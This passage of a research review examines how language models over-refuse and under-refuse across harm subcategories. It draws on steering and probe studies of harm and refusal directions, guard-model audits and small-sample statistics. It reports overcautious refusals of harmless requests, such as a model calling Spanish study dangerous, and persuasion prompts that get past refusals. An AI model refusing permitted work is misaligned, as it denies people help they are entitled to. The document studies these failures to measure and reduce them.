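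In the controlled pair, safety improved most for requests about illegal activity with unclear intent and for malicious requests involving hate. It fell slightly for malicious requests about illegal activity, though Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably less serious. Helpfulness rose in all four harm categories. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 in all four, with the largest improvements in illegal activity, hate and harmful sexual content.

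These categories are too broad to show much about rare subcategories. Illegal activity accounts for 67% of the prompts and includes both cybercrime and chemical weapons. A separate test on 620 prompts related to biological risk is more specific. In the controlled pair, safe completions left safety unchanged and raised helpfulness by about half a point. Among unsafe replies, 14.7% from GPT-5 Thinking carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% from o3.

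People who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illegal behavior. In the controlled pair, they judged 90% of replies safe after safe-completion training and 87% safe after refusal training. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's reply more helpful in 30%. This makes it less likely that the improvement came only from the automated graders' preferences.

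#### Household chemistry

For most household questions, judging whether the answer is harmful would reduce over-refusal without requiring many examples from the subcategory. The model could explain how to store products, ventilate a room or respond to an accident, because none of this helps someone cause harm. It would still refuse a person who says they want to make a neighbour ill.

A warning about which household products not to mix is the difficult case, because it also names a dangerous combination. If the warning were scored as unsafe under a policy written for chemical weapons, the model would learn to withhold it, so household chemistry would still need its own written exemption.

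## Evidence from inside models: shared and category-specific signals of harm

Mushtaq and colleagues linked the spread of refusals between domains to how similarly a model represents those domains internally. Other researchers have studied these representations directly. If a model represents all kinds of harm in much the same way, it can apply what it learned from common subcategories to rare ones. If some kinds of harm have their own signals, what the model learned from other kinds may not be enough to handle them.

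### Extracting a direction and testing it

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A direction is a list of the same length that describes a change in those numbers, such as the change from harmless prompts to harmful ones.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, extract directions from pairs of prompts that match in topic and sentence form but differ in intent. In one pair, both prompts ask for a plan for a hidden indoor growing operation, one for cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes. The method has three steps:

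1. Run every prompt through the model and record the activations at the last token of the user's instruction.
2. Average the activations over the harmful prompts, and separately over the harmless ones.
3. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one.

Most of what the paired prompts have in common cancels out, so the result mainly reflects harm. Park and colleagues did this with 100 pairs for each of 11 categories. They also used 100 pairs drawn from all the categories to get a general harm direction. If v is a category's direction and g is the general direction scaled to length 1, the category residual is

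r = v − (v·g)g

The product v·g measures how far v extends along g, so the subtraction removes everything the category shares with general harm. The residual is the part specific to that category.

A direction may correlate with harm without affecting what the model does. Researchers test for an effect by adding the direction to the activations while the model processes a harmless prompt, which is known as steering. If the model then treats the prompt as harmful, the direction can influence its behavior.

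### Categories that keep a signal of their own

Park and colleagues steered three chat models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with each category's residual. They used 100 harmless prompts, leaving out any that a model already refused. In one test, they asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm. In another, they counted how often the model refused it.

The residuals for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence raised harm judgments most in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The residuals for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and tailored financial advice had little or no effect, so they seem to represent mostly the topic. The models probably recognize harm in these five categories mainly through the general signal.

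The residuals that made prompts look harmful were much the same across models, but the ones that caused refusals varied more. A rank correlation of 1 means two models put the 11 categories in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Models compared | Rank correlation, judging harm | Rank correlation, refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
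| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

With only 11 categories, a correlation of 0.59 falls just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. Adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. A developer could therefore probably use one model to predict which categories have their own harm signal in another, but should test refusals in each model separately.

Some residuals may reflect topic as well as harm. One adult-content pair contrasts a pornographic screenplay with a romantic drama, so the difference between them includes the sexual content itself. Part of the strong effect for adult content may come from a topic the model has learned to treat as harmful.

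The study also provides little evidence about cases where inheritance goes wrong. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, which excludes cases where the model already over-refuses or under-refuses. Each category's direction averages over five subcategories. "Physical harm" combines hazardous-material handling, the nearest match to household chemistry, with self-harm, assault, unsafe practices and weapon making, so the results can't show whether hazardous materials have a signal that weapon making lacks.

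Category and general signals also interact. A residual contains none of the general harm signal at the layer where researchers add it, but adding one usually strengthened that signal in later layers, and by more than adding random directions did. A category's own signal may therefore work partly by strengthening the general one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles.

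### Recognizing harm without refusing

Steering Qwen with the residual for hate, harassment and violence raised its harm judgments by 60.6 percentage points, but Qwen refused only 1% of the prompts. The illegal-activity residual raised harm judgments by only 5.1 points and led Qwen to refuse 7.1% of the prompts. These percentages fit a test of 99 prompts, with 60 more harm judgments and one refusal for the first residual, and five more harm judgments and seven refusals for the second. The difference between one refusal and seven could be partly chance, but the difference between 60 more harm judgments and one refusal could not.

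Weaker steering doesn't explain the lack of refusals, because steering changed the activations of more tokens in the refusal test than in the harm test. However, Park and colleagues detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they could have missed some with unusual wording. Across categories, a larger effect on the harm test usually came with a larger effect on refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 within each model. Hate in Qwen is an exception, but it shows that a model can recognize harm without refusing.

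In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask the model to answer "Certainly" if a prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, adding a harm direction changes the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding a refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changes the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model toward negative replies whether or not the request is harmful. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

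Zhao and colleagues also found the two signals at different places in the prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that chat software adds, they group by whether the model will refuse. When the model wrongly refuses a harmless request, its activations resemble those for other harmless requests at the earlier position and those for refused requests at the later position. So over-refusal can happen even when the model's activations correctly represent the request as harmless.

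If a model labels a question about storing bleach harmless but still refuses to answer it, more examples of harmful chemistry are unlikely to help, and training it on answers to similar questions is a better choice. If it labels the question harmful, the developer also has to correct how it recognizes harm. Before choosing a remedy, a developer could ask the model whether each of the eight harmless household chemistry prompts is harmful, although its answers may not always match its internal signal.

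The internal harm signal can also serve as a guard. Zhao and colleagues report that a classifier based on this signal was 75% accurate on prompts that use persuasion to get around Qwen2's refusals, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model to link its harm and refusal directions more closely. That could reduce under-refusal in a subcategory that the harm signal already detects, but it could also increase refusals of harmless prompts that the signal wrongly marks as harmful.

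Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary by risk category, while refusal directions are more consistent. They suggest that fine-tuning often changes the shared refusal signal. This may be why training on one kind of request can weaken safety on other kinds, as it did in Mushtaq and colleagues' experiments.

### Signals for 55 subcategories

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for harm signals in Llama 3.1 8B one level lower in the taxonomy that Park and colleagues later used, at the 55 subcategories within its 11 categories. For each subcategory, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of activations to separate harmful from harmless text. They trained each probe on ten harmful prompts, close to the twelve available for household chemistry, and ten ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

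A probe's weights also form a direction, and the 55 directions were very similar. In all layers but one, a single dominant direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. This is evidence for a shared core, but it is weaker because the harmless prompts did not match the harmful ones in topic or form. Part of the common direction may reflect the difference in writing style between the two datasets.

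The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data from the same sources. Shah and colleagues then combined all 55 into one detector and tested it on harmful prompts from another benchmark and on school maths problems. Average accuracy fell to 65%, compared with about 50% for guessing. So ten examples were enough for good results on similar data, but not for reliable detection on data from other sources.

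#### Siblings were no more alike than strangers

Shah and colleagues also tested whether subcategories with the same parent have similar directions. They used an algorithm to group the 55 directions by similarity and compared the groups with the taxonomy's 11 parent categories. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. It averaged 0.0003 across 32 layers and never exceeded 0.072.

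If this result is right, harmful prompts in general can help a model recognize harm in a subcategory, but prompts from sibling subcategories help no more than others. For household chemistry, examples of fraud could be as useful as examples about poisons. That seems unlikely, and noise could also explain the result. A dominant direction accounts for nearly all of the similarity, and the small differences that remain come from only ten prompts per subcategory, which may be too few to show whether sibling subcategories are more alike than unrelated ones.

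Models represent differences between categories. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a linear classifier to read ten Aegis2.0 categories from a model's activations at a prompt's last token. A prompt from a given category scored higher on that category than a prompt from outside it between 89% of the time (harassment) and 97% (identity hate). The figure was 95% for suicide and self-harm, which had only 38 test prompts. The training and test data contained only harmful prompts, 10,583 of them in training, so the classifier learned to distinguish kinds of harm. It could help a guard identify a subcategory, but its scores don't measure whether the guard would recognize a harmless question on the same topic.

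### Shared parameters for harmful answers

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied the parameters that models depend on to write harmful answers, rather than the activations that represent a request. These parameters were a very small fraction of the total, and different kinds of harm largely shared them. Impairing the parameters that mattered for malware, for example, also made the models much worse at producing hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The test excluded prompts that belonged to both categories, so overlapping examples don't explain the result.

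The impaired models could still recognize harmful requests, refuse them and explain the danger, so writing harmful answers depends on partly different parameters from recognizing harm. Recognizing harm is also partly separate from refusing.

Part of this organization seems to come from safety training, since models that had it separated harmful answers from ordinary abilities more clearly than models that didn't. The separation also grew with size. It was absent in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and clearest in those with 14 and 32 billion. Orgad and colleagues point out that harmful abilities also become more shared in larger models, so changing one kind of harm may be more likely to affect the rest.

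The change also made models more cautious about harmless questions near a sensitive topic. Orgad and colleagues generated benign questions about financial advice, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. These are the percentages of replies before and after the change:

| Model | Refused, before | Refused, after | Apologized, before | Apologized, after |
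|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 70.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 45.9 |

Llama mostly stopped answering, while the Qwen models tended to apologize and then answer anyway. Scores on general benchmarks changed little, except for a drop in instruction following, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed most of the over-refusal.

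### Several refusal directions with similar effects

Earlier research found a single direction that could turn refusals on or off. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) extracted 11 directions for different kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crime, professional advice, unclear questions and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests that are unclear or beyond the model's abilities.

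Despite these differences, steering with any of the directions increased both refusal and over-refusal. The researchers built a test of 200 prompts on which each model initially made the right decision exactly half the time. After steering, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5% for every direction in all three models, because the extra correct refusals and the extra over-refusals nearly cancelled out.

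Most of these figures come from strong steering, which made models refuse almost everything, so the directions could differ little in their effects. Another version built its directions from individual features, which are recurring patterns that a separate tool finds in the activations. With the direction for professional advice, Gemma refused 97% of the prompts it should decline and 86% of those it should answer, a slightly better balance but still severe over-refusal.

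A developer therefore can't assume that a direction extracted from household chemistry would control refusals in that category alone. Steering with it might make the model refuse more requests in every category. Jain and colleagues, however, controlled some kinds of refusal separately by training a model to produce a different marker for each. So the problem may be steering with a single direction, rather than a general inability to treat categories differently.

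Joad and colleagues explain their results by proposing that many categories of refusal share a small core of features, while a larger set of features is specific to a few styles or subjects. Removing directions also suggested a shared core. In Gemma, a direction extracted from a mixture of all 11 categories accounted for 81% of refusals in a test that mixed all 11, while no single category's direction accounted for more than about 14%.

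#### Transfer can be stronger one way

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of unsafe requests with refusals of questions the model can't answer, such as those about fictional people. It used 213 sets of four prompts, each containing an unsafe request, an unanswerable question, and a closely matched answerable version of each. The two refusal directions had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Unlike the prompts used by Joad and colleagues, these shared a topic and format, so differences in subject may explain some of the lower similarity between Joad's directions.

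A probe trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones. A probe trained on unanswerable questions was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety, where guessing would give 50%. High similarity between two categories therefore doesn't guarantee that each can learn equally well from the other. In a harm taxonomy, a developer should test transfer from sibling subcategories to the rare one, because good transfer in the other direction doesn't show that the rare one will benefit.

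The signals specific to each kind of refusal became prominent mainly in later layers. Son and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model computes the decision to refuse before the reason for it.

#### The form of the refusal

Category-specific directions also affect how a model words its refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared directions for harmful content and for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions were about 75 degrees apart. When the harmful-content direction was added as the model processed questions about itself, it still refused most of them but used different vocabulary. Words about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions produced at most 2.16. The reverse change was much weaker, and each test used only ten prompts.

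Strengthening features linked to harmful content also made the model refuse 8 of 50 ordinary questions. In one refusal, it called learning Spanish "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". The model gave a harmless request both the refusal and the explanation it would give a dangerous one.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds that refusals in ordinary use also differ in style across five clusters of harm categories, and that refusals about suicide and self-harm show the most empathy. The style isn't always appropriate, since models also use friendly, rapport-building language when they refuse severe sexual and violent requests.

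### Implications for pooling

The shared signals support using inheritance to recognize harm. Several methods, including steering, probes and parameter changes, point to a shared core, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of any one of them.

Category residuals suggest where heavy pooling is riskier. If part of the harm signal in hate or adult content is specific to the category, a detector that relies on the general signal may miss rare forms of that content and under-refuse. A developer should then focus scarce labelling effort on harmful examples. Over-refusal is more likely where a residual reflects a topic that the model treats as harmful in itself, and there the developer should focus on labelling borderline-benign prompts.

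None of these measurements determines how strongly to pool. The size of a steering effect depends on how much of the direction researchers add. Park and colleagues used more than twice the strength for Qwen as for the other models, because the lower setting had little effect. A steering effect therefore can't replace τ, the standard deviation between siblings, which determines how much weight the parent should get.

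The studies also examine models after training. When researchers extract a direction from ten or a hundred prompts, they measure what the model learned from a much larger and mostly unknown set of examples. A clear signal for a subcategory therefore doesn't mean a model could learn that subcategory from twelve prompts. Most of the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Orgad and colleagues' results suggest that how models organize harm changes with their size.

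*Harmfulness directions in Olmo* (2026) tracks the directions for harm subcategories across 39 training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. This can show when during training the subcategories begin to separate, but not how many examples the separation requires.

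## Audits of released models by subcategory, and how to measure with few test prompts

Anyone who can send prompts to a released model can count its refusals, without access to its activations or training data. Such audits find large differences between harm categories, although some of these differences come from the tests themselves.

### How unevenly guard models perform

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models on more than 100,000 examples from eight domains, including social media, finance and education. They collected over 1,000 rules from published policies and had language models write examples that break each rule. They then had each example rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic, so half of the test is borderline-benign text.

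On Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. F1 combines recall (the share of harmful examples caught) with precision (the share of flags that are correct). A guard with an F1 of 0.273 and a precision of 70% catches only about one harmful example in six. Even 0.715 is unimpressive, because a guard that flagged everything on a balanced test would score 0.667.

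Most errors were harmful examples that the guards missed. Across the social media tests, average precision was 0.701 and average recall 0.479, which implies that a typical guard flagged about 48% of the harmful examples and 20% of the harmless ones. Low recall leads to under-refusal, but blocking one in five borderline-benign messages would also be a serious over-refusal problem for an application.

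A useless guard model can also have a respectable F1. Kang and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.485 compared with 0.423), and conclude that size alone doesn't guarantee better moderation. But the smaller version's F1 and recall imply a precision of 48% to 50% in every domain, no better than flipping a coin. An audit should therefore report, for each category, both the share of harmful prompts caught and the share of harmless prompts flagged.

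Newer versions of a safety classifier don't improve in every category. Between the first and fourth versions of Llama Guard, average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 to 0.605, and F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. Some declines outside social media were much larger. On examples based on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, F1 fell from 0.644 in the second version to 0.06 in the fourth. A developer who upgraded because of the Instagram average would have lost nearly all detection on the GDPR examples.

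### Benchmarks that disagree about what is unsafe

A guard may score low because its policy differs from the test's. Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) measured how much this matters with Qwen3Guard, a guard model that labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The team trained versions of the guard on data with different proportions of safe and unsafe text, and labeled text controversial wherever the versions' predictions conflicted.

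An operator can then run the guard in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which treats it as safe. These are F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version on three sets of prompts:

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

The guard has the same parameters in both columns, and only the treatment of doubtful cases differs. Strict mode raises the score by 15 points on Aegis and lowers it by 12 to 14 on the other two. So a difference of this size between two guards, or between two categories from different datasets, could come entirely from policy on doubtful cases.

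The disagreement was smaller for models' responses than for users' prompts. The Qwen team suggests that some datasets allow a borderline prompt because the model may still answer it safely, while others block it at the start. The team's average scores for Qwen3Guard use whichever mode did better on each test set. This favors Qwen3Guard, since an operator with real traffic has no correct labels to use in choosing the mode.

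For chat models, the choice of judge can have a similar effect. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 language models. Qwen3.5 27B scored above 99% on all four safety tests judged by versions of Llama Guard, but 42% where the judge was OpenAI's moderation service and 31% where it was Google's Perspective API. The prompts differed too, so the judges may not explain the whole gap, but a single safety score for this model would be of very little use.

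### Over-refusal by category

Deniz and colleagues also measured how much each model's scores varied between the categories of a test. The gap between a model's best and worst category averaged 16.8 points on tests of whether models handle harmful requests safely, and 41.1 points on over-refusal tests. A developer who knows only a model's overall over-refusal rate therefore knows little about its rate in any one category.

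Part of that 41-point gap is noise. XSTest has 450 prompts in 18 categories, or 25 per category if they are evenly spread. If a model's true score were 90% in every category, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 20 points between the best and worst categories. XSTest also includes harmful prompts, so the gap can reflect both over-refusal and under-refusal.

The table gives each model's score on three over-refusal tests, where a higher score means fewer unnecessary refusals. The version of OR-Bench that Deniz and colleagues use contains 1,319 harmless prompts that come close to being harmful, across ten kinds of harm such as deception, self-harm and violence. The differences between whole tests are too large to be due to chance.

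| Model | OKTest | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93 | 90 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 97 | 94 | 66 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73 | 91 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96 | 92 | 15 |

The four models scored almost the same on XSTest. On OR-Bench, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b declined most of the prompts, while Llama 3.3 answered nearly all of them. XSTest relies heavily on alarming words with innocent meanings, which these models have apparently learned to handle. Questions that are actually about a sensitive subject, as most household chemistry questions are, still led to refusals. These models are older than the current leading ones, so the scores are better evidence about the tests than about the models available now.

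#### Describing an image that contains a harmful request

Ren, Nakov and Naseem's *DUAL-Bench* (2025) compared over-refusal across 12 harm categories, with 100 prompts in each. They put harmful written requests into images and asked 18 models to describe the images. The instruction is harmless, and in their view the best reply describes the image and warns about the text.

Child sexual exploitation and self-harm drew the strongest refusals in nearly all the model families. The GPT-5 models refused 25% of the self-harm images and 7% of those about child exploitation, but almost none about privacy or intellectual property.

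The refusal rate needs careful reading, because it also counts replies that describe the image and add a warning. Subtracting those replies changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Described without a warning | Described with a warning | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 85.5% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.1% | 3.2% | 10.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 79.9% | 5.6% | 14.5% |
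| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 0.2% | 70.2% |

Most of the GPT-5 models' "refusals" were the kind of reply that Ren and colleagues consider best. The 25% refusal rate for self-harm probably consists largely of such replies too, so it is weak evidence of over-refusal. GPT-4.1's refusals were real, and they were common in nearly every category. Adding visual noise behind the text raised the model's refusal rate from 70% to 82%, although the image's meaning stayed the same.

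Whether an outright refusal is a mistake also depends on the category. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that writing out a request about child abuse can spread harmful material, and that refusing can be a legitimate design choice. Self-harm is different because someone might upload a friend's message to help the friend. Equal refusal rates in the two categories would therefore not mean equal over-refusal.

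Ren and colleagues made the harmless images by replacing the dangerous item with an innocent one, such as a bomb with a cake. Nearly all the models described these images without difficulty, which confirms that they can read the text. But a question about cakes isn't a borderline-benign prompt, so these images can't show how the models handle such prompts.

### Under-refusal when a request has no harm words

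A category can also score well because its test prompts all contain familiar warning signs. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (Misra, Okite and Mihalcea, 2026) tested this for child safety by giving six models 118 requests, each with a note that the user is a teenager. Of these, 43 were about substance use or sex, such as one asking which e-cigarette to buy first. The other 75 asked for films or television series, with no sign of a harmful subject.

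All six models gave unsuitable replies more often when the request had no harm words. Qwen3.5 27B gave no unsuitable replies to requests with harm words, but 80% of its replies to requests without them were unsuitable, often because it recommended films or series with adult ratings. The gap was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini, 48 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 15 for Gemini 3 Flash.

The two groups differ in more than vocabulary, so the researchers also replaced an adjective in each entertainment request with "explicit" or "naughty". A request for a good film, for example, became a request for an explicit film. In five of the six models, the rate of unsuitable replies fell by between 15 and 57 percentage points, mostly because the models refused more often. In Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose by nearly 60 points.

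Misra and colleagues acknowledge that the new word also changes what the user is asking for. A model may refuse to recommend an explicit film to a teenager just because it understood the request. The experiment is stronger evidence about the original requests, in which the user's age was the only reason for caution and the models often overlooked it.

The right response to a teenager who wants a film is to suggest a suitable one, so this failure isn't strictly under-refusal, and it is milder than helping a teenager buy e-cigarettes. The results also call for caution because the main judge, Qwen3.5 27B, was one of the models under test, although it and two other judges agreed on 85% of the replies they checked.

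The study still shows how inheritance can fail unnoticed. A developer who tested "child safety" with prompts about drugs and sex would have found no failures in Qwen3.5 27B, and might have assumed the model was cautious across the whole parent category. Similarly, if every test prompt about dangerous chemicals mentions poison or weapons, the model's behavior on prompts that mention neither goes untested.

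### Why a category scores badly

An audit can show which categories a model handles poorly, but usually not why. Developers rarely publish how many training examples each category had, so an outsider can't tell whether a category was sparse, hard to recognise or badly defined.

Qwen3Guard identified most kinds of harm well but often mislabelled copyright violations, which Qwen attributes to their rarity. LEG, a small guard model by Islam and Surdeanu, was also weak on copyright even with full training, so rarity may be only part of the explanation. Copyright is the largest subcategory in SafeAtlas-VL, so a category that is sparse in one taxonomy can be plentiful in another.

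Identity misrepresentation may have a different problem, because the MLCommons industry taxonomy, which Llama Guard follows, has no category for it. A guard trained on that taxonomy could therefore miss fake identities, and more examples of its existing categories would not help.

Three further tests could narrow down the cause:

- If independent annotators disagree about a category's prompts, its definition probably needs work before anyone collects more data.
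- If the guard improves when its instructions include the test's definition, it was probably applying a different rule.
- If neither applies, the developer can retrain with extra examples. A clear improvement suggests that the category was sparse, and little change suggests that it is hard to recognise from text alone.

Outsiders can usually run the first test, and the second if the guard accepts written rules. Only the developer or someone else with the guard's weights can run the third.

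### What ten prompts can show

If a model refuses two of an auditor's ten harmless household chemistry questions, the observed over-refusal rate is 20%, but the true rate could be very different. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples.

| Prompts refused | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
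| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 20% | 18% to 23% |

With two refusals in ten, the model might refuse anywhere from one harmless question in seventeen to one in two. The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, would put the lower end at an impossible −5%. The first row matters most for under-refusal, because if a model answers none of ten harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be over a quarter.

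Comparisons between subcategories are even less certain. If a model refuses two of ten harmless prompts in one subcategory and six of ten in another, the rates differ by 40 points. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that a random division of the eight refusals would be at least this uneven, which here is 17%. Misra and colleagues used this test to compare their two groups of requests and found statistically significant gaps for five models, but not for Gemini 3 Flash, which had a gap of 15 points.

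Testing the same prompts before and after a change is often more informative. McNemar's exact test uses only the prompts where the decision changed. Suppose refusals on 50 harmless prompts fall from 15 to 8 because the model now answers seven prompts it used to refuse and refuses no new ones. The probability of a result this one-sided by chance is about 1.6%. If the same totals came from two separate sets of 50 prompts, the probability of a difference at least this large by chance would be about 15%. With the twelve household chemistry prompts, reaching the usual 5% level would take at least six changed decisions, and six would be enough only if all went in the same direction.

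These methods are frequentist, so their guarantees concern how often a procedure would be right over many repeated samples. Their main advantage for a rare subcategory is that they use only that subcategory's results. An exact 95% binomial interval covers the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples, whatever that rate is and however the sibling subcategories behave. For two refusals in ten, the interval runs from 3% to 56%, which is wide but doesn't depend on the choice of parent category.

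The guarantee assumes that the prompts are independent and represent what people ask. Ten paraphrases of one question about bleach provide much less evidence than ten different questions, so an exact interval computed from the paraphrases would be too narrow.

### Pooling test results across categories

An auditor who finds these intervals too wide can borrow information from other categories, as a developer does in training. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, do this for tests with fewer than about 20 results each. Applied to refusals, their approach treats every reply as a yes/no outcome with probability p, and models the logarithm of the odds of refusal as a sum:

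log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + effect of the model + effect of the parent category + effect of the subcategory

The framework estimates all the effects together, along with how much subcategories typically differ, which partially pools each subcategory's refusal rate with its parent category's. It can also include terms for groups of similar prompts, so that ten paraphrases of one question don't count as ten independent questions.

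The model produces a probability distribution over the rate for each subcategory, which is useful when a decision depends on a threshold. For example, if a developer won't accept an over-refusal rate above 10%, the model can give the probability that the rate for household chemistry exceeds that limit. A single estimate of 9.9% or 10.1% would make the developer too confident that the rate is below or above it.

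Luettgau and colleagues compare their method with t-tests, which need roughly 20 to 30 results per group and assume that the data are approximately normal. This overstates the case against conventional statistics, because Fisher's test and exact intervals have neither requirement. They also say that the Bayesian model can show that two rates are equivalent if their intervals overlap fully. This would be a poor rule with ten prompts per subcategory, because a lack of data can make both intervals wide enough to overlap.

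#### How much precision pooling adds

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tested a simpler method called empirical Bayes, which estimates the strength of pooling from the data instead of starting with a prior for it. They wanted to know how accurately language models answer questions on narrow topics. Their method has three steps:

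1. Calculate the model's raw accuracy on each topic.
2. Train a regression on the results to predict accuracy from a description of the topic, the model's confidence and which model it is.
3. Average the raw figure and the prediction, giving the prediction more weight when the topic has few questions or the regression has been reliable.

The weights follow the shrinkage formula, with the regression's prediction in place of the parent's average. The researchers fitted the regression on half of the topics and applied it to the other half, then swapped the halves, so that it was never tested on its own training data.

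They drew small samples from large datasets 1,000 times and compared each estimate with the accuracy on the full dataset. On multiple-choice questions, empirical Bayes reduced squared error by an average of 30% compared with raw averages and 20% compared with the regression alone. Raw averages would need about 43% more data to achieve the same 30% reduction, so an empirical Bayes estimate from ten prompts would be about as accurate as a raw average from fourteen.

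The 95% intervals were about 20% narrower than the raw ones. Most contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time, so some fell short of the 95% target. An ordinary 90% interval is 16% narrower than a 95% one, so lower reliability may explain part of the narrowing.

Pooling didn't help everywhere. On text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, empirical Bayes had 60% higher error than raw averages, though both errors were small. Raw averages are hard to improve on when most groups have plenty of data.

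Fogliato and colleagues removed groups of inputs from the regression one at a time and found that its accuracy depended mostly on which model was being tested and on that model's confidence. Topic descriptions added little. The regression was therefore predicting something close to each model's overall accuracy, which works only if a model performs similarly across topics. Over-refusal rates seem to vary a lot between categories, so the gain from the regression could be smaller for refusals, unless parent categories predict refusal rates better than topic descriptions predicted accuracy.

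An auditor who applies the method to refusals must also estimate the noise carefully. If a model refuses none of ten prompts, the usual formula for the variance of a proportion gives zero. The method would then treat the result as perfectly reliable and do no pooling, even though zero refusals in ten prompts is compatible with a true refusal rate of 28%. Using the average variance across subcategories avoids this.

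### The subcategory that pooling hides

The main objection to pooling test results is that it makes an unusual subcategory look more normal, when audits exist largely to find such subcategories. In the child-safety study, complete pooling of Qwen3.5 27B's results would give every subcategory a failure rate of 51%, although the model failed on 0% of requests about drugs and sex and 80% of those about entertainment. Partial pooling also pulls estimates toward the average, but less strongly.

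An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a model refuses an average of 5% of harmless questions across the subcategories of "dangerous chemicals", and this parent category's average counts as 20 extra prompts. The last column gives the chance that an ordinary subcategory of "dangerous chemicals" would have at least as many refusals.

| Household questions refused | Raw rate and 95% interval | Pooled rate and 95% interval | Chance in an ordinary subcategory |
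|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 20% (6% to 51%) | 10% (2% to 23%) | 1 in 9 |
| 3 of 10 | 30% (11% to 60%) | 13% (4% to 27%) | 1 in 30 |
| 6 of 10 | 60% (31% to 83%) | 23% (10% to 40%) | 1 in 2,300 |
| 30 of 50 | 60% (46% to 72%) | 44% (33% to 56%) | 1 in 670,000 |

If the model's true refusal rate on household questions is 60%, the pooled interval excludes that rate after ten prompts and still does after 50. A reader who saw only the pooled column would think the problem was less than half as bad as it is, and the narrow interval would make the wrong figure look more trustworthy than the right one.

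Raw figures also mislead. Among 50 ordinary subcategories with ten prompts each, one or two would have three or more refusals by chance. A developer who relaxed the rules for those subcategories would be reacting to noise and could cause under-refusal where nothing was wrong.

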